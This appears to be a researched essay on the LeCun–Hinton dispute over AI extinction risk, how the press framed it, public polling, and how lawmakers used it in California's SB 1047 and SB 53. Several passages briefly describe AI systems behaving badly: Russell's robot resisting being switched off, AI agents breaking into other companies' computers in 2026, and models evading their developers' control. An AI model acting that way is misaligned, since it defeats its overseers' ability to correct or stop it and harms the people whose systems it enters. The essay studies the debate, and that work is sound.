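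Another recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drew on 272 experts, 269 of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Their answers therefore don't show what the average AI researcher thinks, though these experts may well know more about the dangers. It was also a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers between rounds. That helps them notice what they have missed, but it means that similar answers can't be counted as independent opinions.

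### Unfamiliarity and unconcern

One explanation for the disagreement is that many AI experts have never studied the arguments that AI is dangerous. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, about 10% of those invited. Most were academics, and about 9% were AI safety researchers. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Even LeCun could accept the first statement, since he has spent years on a design that he thinks would make AI safe.

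Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the technical name for the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

The experts who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising machines more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew that term, 15% thought people could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it.

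Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, and that more would worry if they read it. But the worry could come first, since people who are concerned about AI have more reason to study the subject. People who can explain what a rising sign is probably believe in astrology more than average, but this is no evidence for astrology. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a median estimate of the chance of extinction of 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little. They warn that concern may have led people to think about it. Safety researchers probably also account for part of the link between knowledge and concern in Field's survey, because most of them came from an AI safety fellowship, so they knew the vocabulary and had chosen to work on the problem.

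In one part of the survey, Field tested cause and effect by randomly assigning each expert a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology, including one by Russell, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were too small to be reliable. This is evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't read the arguments, but it is weak because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it. A better experiment would randomly assign researchers to a full course on AI safety and ask for their opinions a year later.

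Unfamiliarity with the arguments may still explain why an ordinary conference author gives extinction little thought, but it can't explain LeCun's position. He debated instrumental goals with Stuart Russell in 2019 and understood Russell's example of a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch the coffee. He thought a competent engineer would never build such a robot.

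## How the press presented divided "godfathers" and what the public concluded

Few people compare LeCun's track record with Hinton's. Most learn of the disagreement from a headline and the first few lines of an article, so a journalist has already decided for them what it is about. Researchers call this framing. Journalists frame a subject by emphasizing some parts and leaving out others, which makes some conclusions easier for readers to reach. For example, an article about a nuclear power station can accurately focus on either cheap electricity or radioactive waste.

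False balance is reporting that presents two sides as equally supported when they are not. The best-known example is coverage of climate change. For years, many newspapers quoted a scientist who blamed human activity alongside a sceptic who didn't, although nearly all climate scientists agreed with the first.

### The headlines

At first some journalists missed the division. On 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement appeared, Fortune (2023) opened an article about Bengio by reporting that the three godfathers "aren't thrilled with how the technology is evolving" and were warning the industry to slow down. Readers who stopped after three paragraphs would not have learned that LeCun disagreed. Much further down, the article described him as far less worried and quoted him asking, "Why slow down the progress of knowledge and science?"

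Two weeks later, Taylor's headline in the same magazine contrasted LeCun with the "almost half" of chief executives who feared that AI could destroy humanity. The executives were 119 people at an invitation-only summit at Yale. Of these, 34% thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity within ten years and 8% within five, while 58% said that it could never happen and that they were not worried. LeCun therefore agreed with most of the executives. He also told reporters there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, although not for many years. Hinton also thinks machines will outsmart people, but the headline gave no indication that the two agreed about anything.

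By the autumn the press was presenting the dispute as a quarrel. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* described an exchange between LeCun and Bengio on Facebook and put Hinton on "Team AI Might Kill Us All". The exchange began when LeCun asked experts who did not believe in the extinction threat to speak up. He was asking for public rejections of the claim from people whose reputations matched those of its supporters. The Peak concluded that the experts differ greatly in how far they trust people to reduce the danger, which describes the dispute better than its headline does.

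Other outlets focused on the conflict. Business Insider's *Threat or not?* used the word "spar" for the godfathers' disagreement, and Benzinga followed in November with *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*. Benzinga wrote that Hinton had "long been advocating for a pause in AI development", but he had not signed the pause letter that March and had been warning the public for only six months. Benzinga may have assumed that he supported a pause because others who warned about AI did.

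VentureBeat counted Ng as a godfather, which made the godfathers evenly split, two against two, instead of two against one. The same article showed that Ng and LeCun were not saying the same thing. Ng had told an Australian newspaper that large technology companies were "lying" about some of the risks, and LeCun responded, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used." The Conversation asked five experts whether AI posed an existential risk and announced that "Three out of five said no", a majority that one different answer would have reversed.

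In October 2026 Forlini introduced LeCun as the only one of the three "godfathers" who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. That was accurate, but it made him look like the last one left to convince, whereas the headlines of 2023 had presented him as one side of a debate. The next day Constantin led with LeCun's insult to Dario Amodei. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, on the French site Developpez.com, went further and described a head-on clash between LeCun's and Amodei's visions of the industry. Amodei had replaced Hinton and Bengio as LeCun's opponent. Readers are more likely to suspect a chief executive of self-interest than a retired professor, so the choice of opponent affects how convincing LeCun seems.

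### What two camps leave out

A reader who knew only which camp these scientists were in would misjudge what they think. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell are in the same camp, though they disagreed in Toronto about whether superhuman machines are coming. LeCun and Bengio are in opposite camps, but both worry about a few companies controlling AI.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) objects to dividing people into a different pair of camps, Ethics and Alignment. Stereotypically, the Ethics camp cares about present harms such as bias, and the Alignment camp about uncontrollable machines. Much of the paper's argument also applies to the division between the godfathers. It lists questions that divide people in other ways, such as whether intelligence is a measurable quantity, whether open models will be a serious danger, and whether companies gain from talk of extinction.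 You can't infer someone's answers to the other questions from their answer to one.

They also worry that when everyone has to belong to a camp, it becomes easier to stereotype opponents and harder to hold a mixed view. One remedy they suggest is the "surprising validator", a person who says publicly that the other side is right about something. LeCun's concession about the safety of scaled-up language models could have made him one. But the concession doesn't fit a story in which he is the godfather who isn't worried, and headline writers much preferred his phrase "preposterously ridiculous".

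Bristow and colleagues say that news and social media exaggerate the conflict, though they didn't measure any coverage. They point out that publishers benefit from stories about extinction because drama attracts readers. A public row between old friends also attracts readers.

Counting only prizewinners also leaves out Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano on the worried side, and Melanie Mitchell and Jordan on the other. It excludes Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell too, though they would fit on either side of a story about whether AI is dangerous.

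### Whether "divided" was fair

Judging whether a report is falsely balanced requires knowing how expert opinion is actually divided. Climate reporters could compare their articles with the near-unanimous view of climate scientists, but AI researchers had no such consensus. Those surveyed in 2023 were split over whether an outcome as bad as extinction had at least a 10% chance, so it was accurate to report that experts were divided on that question.

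It was less true of other claims. Few researchers thought extinction likely, so a two-sided article on whether AI *will* kill everyone made the pessimists look more numerous than they were. Most members of the field's main professional society agreed with LeCun that enlarging present systems probably wouldn't produce human-level AI, so an article that presented him as a lone dissenter on that question understated his support.

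"Divided" was therefore fair, and much fairer than Fortune's description of three worried godfathers. The worse fault was that many headlines omitted the claim the scientists disagreed about.

Studies of larger samples, which are a better guide to most coverage than individual headlines, suggest that extinction was not the main subject. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading US daily newspapers wrote cautiously about AI and paid more attention to its everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found that all three newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, and it found continuing power struggles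 among governments, companies, experts and citizens. The godfathers' disagreement would fit easily into coverage of that kind.

Another study, which *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises, found four narratives in AI news instead of two: existential risk, immediate harm to society, a balance of risks, and effective accelerationism, the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible. How much the news covers conflict over AI also seems to depend on the country. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) cites research suggesting that mainstream Canadian media are reluctant to cover controversies over AI, even though two of the best-known people in this dispute live in Canada.

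No published study seems to have counted how often articles about extinction quoted both a worried scientist and an unworried one. Showing that false balance was common would require that count and a comparison with surveys of researchers. Searching for headlines about quarrelling godfathers isn't enough, because it misses articles that quoted only Hinton.

### What happens when people hear that experts agree

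*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) attributes the public's mixed opinions about AI partly to disagreement among experts such as LeCun and Hinton. This is plausible, but Jedlička doesn't test it. The best indirect evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tell people that scientists agree.

Most of these experiments concern climate change. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues tested a message about the consensus on 1,104 Americans. They proposed that people first learn that more scientists agree than they had thought, then become more convinced that climate change is real and caused by humans, and then worry more and support action. Their experiment supported this sequence.

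A much larger test found that telling people about a scientific consensus changed their idea of what scientists think more than it changed their own beliefs. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* had 10,527 participants and measured effects in standard deviations, so that different scales could be compared. The message corrected people's idea of what scientists think by 0.47 standard deviations. That would put the average reader ahead of about 68% of the people who didn't read it, where 50% would mean no effect. Beliefs about climate change moved by only 0.06 to 0.10, or 52 to 54%. The effect on worry was 0.05 and could have been zero, and the message did not directly increase support for public action.

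The equivalent research on AI is about its benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, February 2026) reports two experiments, with preregistered hypotheses, in which people saw messages about scientific consensus on socially beneficial AI. The messages made people think scientists agreed more, which in turn made them more hopeful and more favourable towards AI. These changes increased their support for AI research and their willingness to raise awareness of it.

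Changes in belief contributed more to the effect among people who doubted that scientists could work together well, while hope contributed more among those who were confident they could. Public quarrels could plausibly reduce that confidence, but the experiments did not test this.

These results suggest that LeCun's dissent weakened Hinton's warning, because people can't come to believe that experts agree while two prizewinners contradict each other on the news. But the inference is shaky, because hope about useful AI may not behave like fear of extinction, and the effects in the AI study are indirect. Researchers can randomly assign a message but not the belief or hope that follows it, so they are less sure of the later steps than of the first. If the climate results are any guide, hearing that experts disagree would mostly change what people think experts believe and would have little effect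 on how worried they are themselves.

Nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment, which would show disagreeing AI experts to some readers and not to others. It would need three groups. One would read nothing about extinction, another would read Hinton's warning, and the third would read the warning together with LeCun's reply. If N, H and B are the shares of each group who are concerned afterwards, then

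share of the warning's effect cancelled = (H − B) / (H − N)

If 50% of the first group were concerned, 60% of the second and 54% of the third, LeCun would have cancelled six of the ten percentage points that Hinton added. About 1,500 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of five points. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than twice as many people in total for their experiments, in which extinction headlines raised concern but no scientist answered them.

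The closest thing to a test of how expert disagreement affects public opinion is an unplanned comparison between polls on the proposed pause in AI development. YouGov found 58 to 61% in favour and 19 to 23% against, depending on the wording. Soon afterwards, in April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about the pause. It told them only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter calling for it, and briefly explained why others disagreed. Support was 51% and opposition 25%.

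The opposing view probably didn't cause the whole difference between the two polls, because one of YouGov's own versions also included a statement of opposition and 60% of people still supported the pause. Even if it did, it lowered support by seven to ten points, and twice as many people still supported the pause as opposed it. It may also have had no effect, since the polls used different samples and wording, and "technology leaders" are not eminent scientists.

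### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of people at a public lecture at Harvard, where they heard the case that AI could cause human extinction along with some objections. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that the event was about. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

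About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after, estimating the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
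|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject before. The expert row is too small to mean much, since its 20% is two of ten people.

The evening shows that objections do not automatically cancel a warning, at least when the person giving the warning can answer them. It is much weaker evidence about LeCun, because Kestin raised the objections as a moderator, whereas a counter-endorsement needs someone of standing who believes them. The Munk Debate had two such people, and the published vote there moved three points the other way. The two events are hard to compare, though, because they had different audiences, speakers and questions.

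The Harvard audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, and 93% already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. No comparison group heard a different talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just listened to an argument for danger may have felt pressure to report greater danger. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than those who stayed, the true shift was smaller.

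### What the polls can show

In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). Three years earlier, 70% of US voters had agreed with the wording of the extinction statement.

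| Date | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2023 | US, YouGov, cited by Rethink Priorities | Concerned that AI might end the human race? | 18% very, 28% somewhat |
| July 2023 | 1,001 US voters, YouGov, cited by Kestin and Soares | Agree with the extinction statement? | 70% agreed |
| 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates, cited by Kestin and Soares | Agree with the extinction statement? | About 40% agreed |
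| September 2026 | US adults, Quinnipiac | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% somewhat or very |

The 70% and 73% figures come from different questions, so they do not show a small rise. Someone can agree that preventing extinction should be a global priority without feeling concerned about it. The first and last rows are a better comparison and suggest that concern rose from 46% to 73%, though different pollsters asked and the wording was not identical.

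Even polls that use the same statement get different results. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports an earlier survey in which 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement and 26% disagreed. Agreement was 11 points higher in YouGov's poll that July.

Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample for their reasons. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more, 23% that AI would not cause extinction and 22% that it was not a threat yet. About 9% said that people would keep AI under control. Disagreement among scientists was not one of the themes the researchers found. Some people gave reasons that sound like LeCun's, such as that someone could just switch the computer off. They may have absorbed the dissenters' arguments without remembering who made them, or they may equally have thought of these reasons themselves.

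People can also tell a pollster they are concerned about AI without worrying about it much. In April 2023, 72% of Americans told Rethink Priorities that in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who picked nuclear war.

There are possible explanations for this calm other than the dissenters' influence. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three would be true even if LeCun had agreed with Hinton. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction had the least potential to mobilise them, while jobs and children had the most. They want stronger regulation and were looking for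 messages that would help achieve it. They wrote in November 2025, before the rogue agents and resignations of 2026 gave people something more concrete to fear.

The public may not give either camp's scientists much credit. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated AI scientists' trustworthiness at 2.97 out of 5 in February 2025, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. Their largest worry was about unintended consequences. People who think AI scientists don't foresee the results of their work might well believe a warning from one more readily than a reassurance, although the survey didn't test this. Political ideology explained only 2% of the differences in opinion about AI scientists, against 31% for climate scientists, so Americans' views of AI scientists were not strongly divided along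 political lines at that point.

High public concern is evidence that the dissenters did not completely neutralise the warnings. If they had, concern would be about as high as if Hinton and Bengio had kept quiet, and it is hard to believe that 73% of Americans would have been concerned anyway. It is possible, though, because people had films about murderous robots long before 2023, and in 2026 they had news of AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. LeCun does not think he has calmed anyone. He told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone had terrified the public, and Forlini agreed.

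No poll can measure how many people would be concerned if LeCun, Ng and the others had said nothing, which might be 74% or 90%. If the dissent only reduces concern, it can't have kept more than 27% of Americans from saying they were concerned, because the rest said so in the 2026 poll. It could also have turned many "very" answers into "somewhat", and people who are only somewhat concerned may be less likely to write to a legislator.

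## How lawmakers used the disagreement

Lawmakers leave better evidence of what persuaded them than poll respondents do, because they give reasons in letters and veto messages. If the dissenters neutralised the warnings, officials who rejected safety laws should have pointed to the split among scientists, or at least repeated the dissenters' arguments. California is the best place to check, because eminent scientists campaigned for and against the same bill there in 2024, and the outcome depended on the governor's signature.

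### What SB 1047 required

Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state's attorney general. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and they would have had to be able to turn such a model off. Fortune (2024) reported in July that the bill would forbid the release of any model with an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm" and require yearly audits.

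The bill's definition of "critical harm" covered much more than extinction. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus lists mass casualties, weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and serious felonies that a model commits by itself. A legislator could therefore think Hinton was entirely wrong about extinction and still vote for the bill. Marcus defended it, although he tells people not to worry about extinction by 2030.

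Hinton and Bengio supported the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which they signed with Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. They called the bill the "bare minimum". Companies would assess their own risks and would not need a licence or a government agency's permission. They also answered investors who had dismissed the bill as a response to science fiction, arguing that if the risks were fictional, companies should have no problem with being accountable for them. That doesn't follow, because a company would pay for audits and lawyers whether or not the danger was real.

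Ng told Fortune that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but that SB 1047 was not. Lovely (2024) reported in The Nation that LeCun asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". According to VentureBeat, a day after Hinton endorsed the bill, LeCun said that many of its supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He attributed this partly to inexperience, though he probably did not mean Hinton's.

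Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was the scientist who mattered most to the bill's opponents. She led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures on which deep learning had its breakthrough in 2012, and journalists call her the "godmother of AI". Li (2024) argued against the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, published in Fortune on 6 August 2024. According to heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*, her two main objections were that the bill made developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models and required a kill switch. Someone who shared all of Hinton's fears could raise these objections to the law, so her article was not a counter-endorsement in the sense that LeCun's interviews are.

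The kill switch was a real problem for open models, as the lawyer Mark Lemley explains in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, though he adds that the bill's drafters had made changes to reduce it. The version that reached the governor applied only to models a developer directly controlled. Bengio (2024) replied to Li in the same magazine nine days after her article, expressing enormous respect for her work and calling the bill a "light touch".

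### One article, many letters

Li's article spread quickly among people who wanted to stop the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce publicised it the next day in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. On 15 August eight California Democrats in the US Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, soon joined them. Lovely, in *With Newsom’s veto, big tech beats democracy*, reports that the members' letter and Pelosi's statement both cited Li prominently. Pelosi said that people viewed Li as "California's top AI academic and researcher". A group of trade associations and think tanks then sent its own letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, which cited the letter from the members of Congress.

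Anyone in the governor's office who read all of this saw Li's opinion repeatedly. As with the followers of Goldman's guru, the repetition in later letters added little evidence that she was right, though each letter added political pressure. Wiener used famous scientists in the same way. In his press release on the California State Senate website, he called Hinton and Bengio the "Godfathers of AI" and the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Fortune (2024) wrote that Pelosi and her colleagues "side with" the godmother (Li), and listed the godfathers among the bill's supporters.

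Pelosi's decision to quote Li is the clearest sign that one eminent scientist can offset another in politics. It let her present the choice as one between experts, so she didn't have to explain why she knew better than two Turing Award winners. Li may not have changed Pelosi's mind, since a politician who already opposed the bill would also have looked for a scientist to quote.

Two of the eight members came closest to citing scientific disagreement as a reason to wait. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly on 19 August that there was "significant disagreement within the AI safety field" about its scope, categories and definitions. They concluded that there was no basis in evidence for such a restrictive law "at this time". They did not mention LeCun, Ng or the disagreement among the prizewinners. They cited Emily Bender, who had testified to a House committee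 in October 2023; a paper on how the field defines safety; and research disputing that language models suddenly gain new abilities as they grow. They also said that their opinion rested substantially on advice from the committee's scientists, engineers and lawyers.

Their argument from disagreement is weak. Experts who disagree about how to classify a danger may still agree that it exists, and if they are unsure how large it is, it could be larger than expected as well as smaller. The letter had better arguments, such as that a model published in any other state would reach California through the internet, and that the bill could strengthen the largest companies by burdening small ones.

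The legislature still passed the bill, by 32 votes to 1 in the State Senate and 48 to 16 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. The share of votes against rose from 3% in the Senate in May, before Li's article, to 25% in the Assembly in late August, after it. Li may have contributed to the increase, but companies had also lobbied all summer, the text had changed and the two chambers have different members. Overriding a veto would have required two-thirds of the Assembly's 80 members, or 54, six more than had voted for the bill.

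### The veto and the governor's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) names no scientist and no company. He gives roughly these reasons:

- The bill covered models because they were large and expensive, although smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be equally dangerous. It could therefore give people "a false sense of security".
- It ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.
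- It lacked a basis in evidence about how AI systems and their abilities are developing.
- It might hold back innovation that benefits the public.

The second reason resembles Ng's advice to the US Senate to regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone. The third is close to what Lofgren and Eshoo had written, and the fourth is what Li, LeCun and the trade groups had all said. The first is hardly a dissenter's argument, and it is a strange reason for having no law at all, because if small models are dangerous too, the obvious remedy is a law that covers more models.

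Newsom also rejected what LeCun and Ng say about the danger. He told the legislature that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and that he disagreed with those who say "there's no problem here to solve". He probably did not think the dissenters had refuted Hinton, though he may have written this to ease the disappointment of the bill's supporters.

The same day, Newsom asked Li to help lead the work on what should come next. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) calls her the "godmother of AI" in its first sentence. Her two colleagues were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. The announcement presents the appointment as continuing a partnership with Stanford and Berkeley that began after a 2023 executive order,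 before SB 1047 existed. Newsom might well have chosen Li even without her article, though the appointment looks like a reward for it. Still, he picked the bill's best-known scientific opponent when he could also have added Bengio or Russell, who also teaches at Berkeley.

### Scientists, companies and jobs

Li's influence is hard to separate from the industry's because she was both a scientist and a start-up founder. Fortune (2024) reported that her company, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Lovely complains that neither her article nor the congressional statements mentioned the company or its backing from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that fought the bill. World Labs could not easily have spent $100 million on training one model, so it would probably have been exempt for some time, and her own financial interest was therefore indirect.

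Companies and their associations had plenty of influence without her. OpenAI opposed the bill, although Hinton and employees of leading AI companies signed a statement supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Newsom wrote near the start of his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The risk of losing those employers could have been enough to make him cautious, whatever scientists said. But he had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous 30 days, so he was not simply refusing to regulate the industry.

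The public documents show which arguments officials were willing to use, but not what Newsom heard in private or which argument persuaded him. An official worried about job losses has good reason to talk about evidence instead. The dissenters' claim that extinction is science fiction came up in the debate, but Newsom did not adopt it. At most, the record supports the conclusion that scientists who opposed the bill made the veto easier to defend.

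### What followed in 2025

Li's group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025. The California Governor's Office (2025) said the report would guide the development of AI in the state. On 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It sets transparency standards for developers of advanced AI and follows the group's recommendations, according to the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025). Li, Cuéllar and Chayes called for AI policy to keep emphasising "thoughtful scientific review" in a joint statement included in the signing announcement (California Governor's Office, 2025).

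SB 53 is close to what remains of SB 1047 after removing the parts its opponents disliked most. Lofgren and Eshoo had named some provisions they could support, and all of these reappeared:

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Lofgren and Eshoo supported it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing service for researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
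| Public reporting on safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No | No |

California ended up with a weaker law a year after the veto, but the law still covers the risk that worries Hinton. Its definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, if that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. If the dissenters did contribute to the veto, they helped to delay and weaken the state's response but did not prevent it.

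### Europe, with the same scientists

European lawmakers heard the same disagreement and decided differently. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists loss of control among the systemic risks of the most capable models. The scientists had been arguing in public for most of 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, contrary to Constantin's claim that Europe settled the argument before it began.

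The recital doesn't endorse Hinton's view, mention extinction or give any probabilities. Recitals explain a law without creating duties, although the Act separately requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The recital cites "international approaches" that have identified the need to pay attention to such risks, which means other governments and not any scientist. Scientists did reach European leaders, however. In her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the 2023 extinction statement and didn't mention those who rejected it.

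The split among famous scientists is unlikely to explain by itself why SB 1047 failed, because the EU's AI Act covered loss of control despite the same split. The economic stakes differed, since California had most of the leading companies and Europe had few. The political process differed too. A single governor could block SB 1047, while the Act was a compromise among many governments and parties. Two cases can't show which difference mattered.

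### From the Senate in 2023 to the White House in 2026

LeCun and Ng both took their case to Washington in 2023. LeCun, then at Meta, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in September that AI research and models should stay open. Ng gave the December forum his one-in-10-million estimate and his warning about large companies shutting out competitors. Neither Newsom's veto message nor the letter from Lofgren and Eshoo mentions this testimony. Congress passed no law restricting the most powerful models, as both men wanted, but Bengio and colleagues were already blaming gridlock in 2024, and gridlock could explain the inaction even if the testimony had no influence.

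By September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the person in Washington whose words most resembled LeCun's. He said the break-in at Hugging Face was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). Forlini noted that LeCun shares this belief.

LeCun and Bessent agree about who was at fault but draw different conclusions. LeCun thinks that incidents caused by bad engineering are no reason to fear AI. Bessent was concerned with who should pay. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* that he accused the companies of predicting a 10% chance of extinction and then asking the government to take over their liability, and said they could "slow down any time they want to". He did not say that the 10% was wrong. Liability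 is a sensible answer to a hacked database, because Hugging Face can go to court, but a poor answer to extinction, which would leave nobody to sue or collect damages.

Bessent also has concerns about AI. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that he was privately alarmed by the government's slow progress. In October he criticised "alarmism" but accepted the need for safe development and more cooperation with China, according to *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026). *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) adds that the United States planned to propose a system with China for warning of AI incidents.

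President Trump went further than Bessent. When reporters asked on 10 September 2026 whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that he talked about China, which he thought the United States led by about a year. In the same week, the European Commission called for global rules. In these remarks, neither Trump nor Bessent gave the split among scientists as a reason to wait.

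Politicians who want to quote someone against the warnings also need a scientist less than they did in 2024. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, Hong (2026) gives that role to the head of a chipmaker. Huang said that the doomsday scenarios were "not grounded in science" and that governments should first apply existing laws on hacking and harmful products. Yildirim asked why nobody was doing so. OpenAI was known to have faced little legal action over the break-in beyond a Senate inquiry and an investigation by Alabama's attorney general.

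LeCun opposes slowing AI development, whether companies or governments propose it. He has rejected the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's proposal for a treaty. 박지은 reported that in Seoul on 12 October he also argued against the slower pace that Amodei and Altman had called for, again on the grounds that AI advances gradually. Even if it does, a treaty might still be useful, as the one that helped end Project Orion was.
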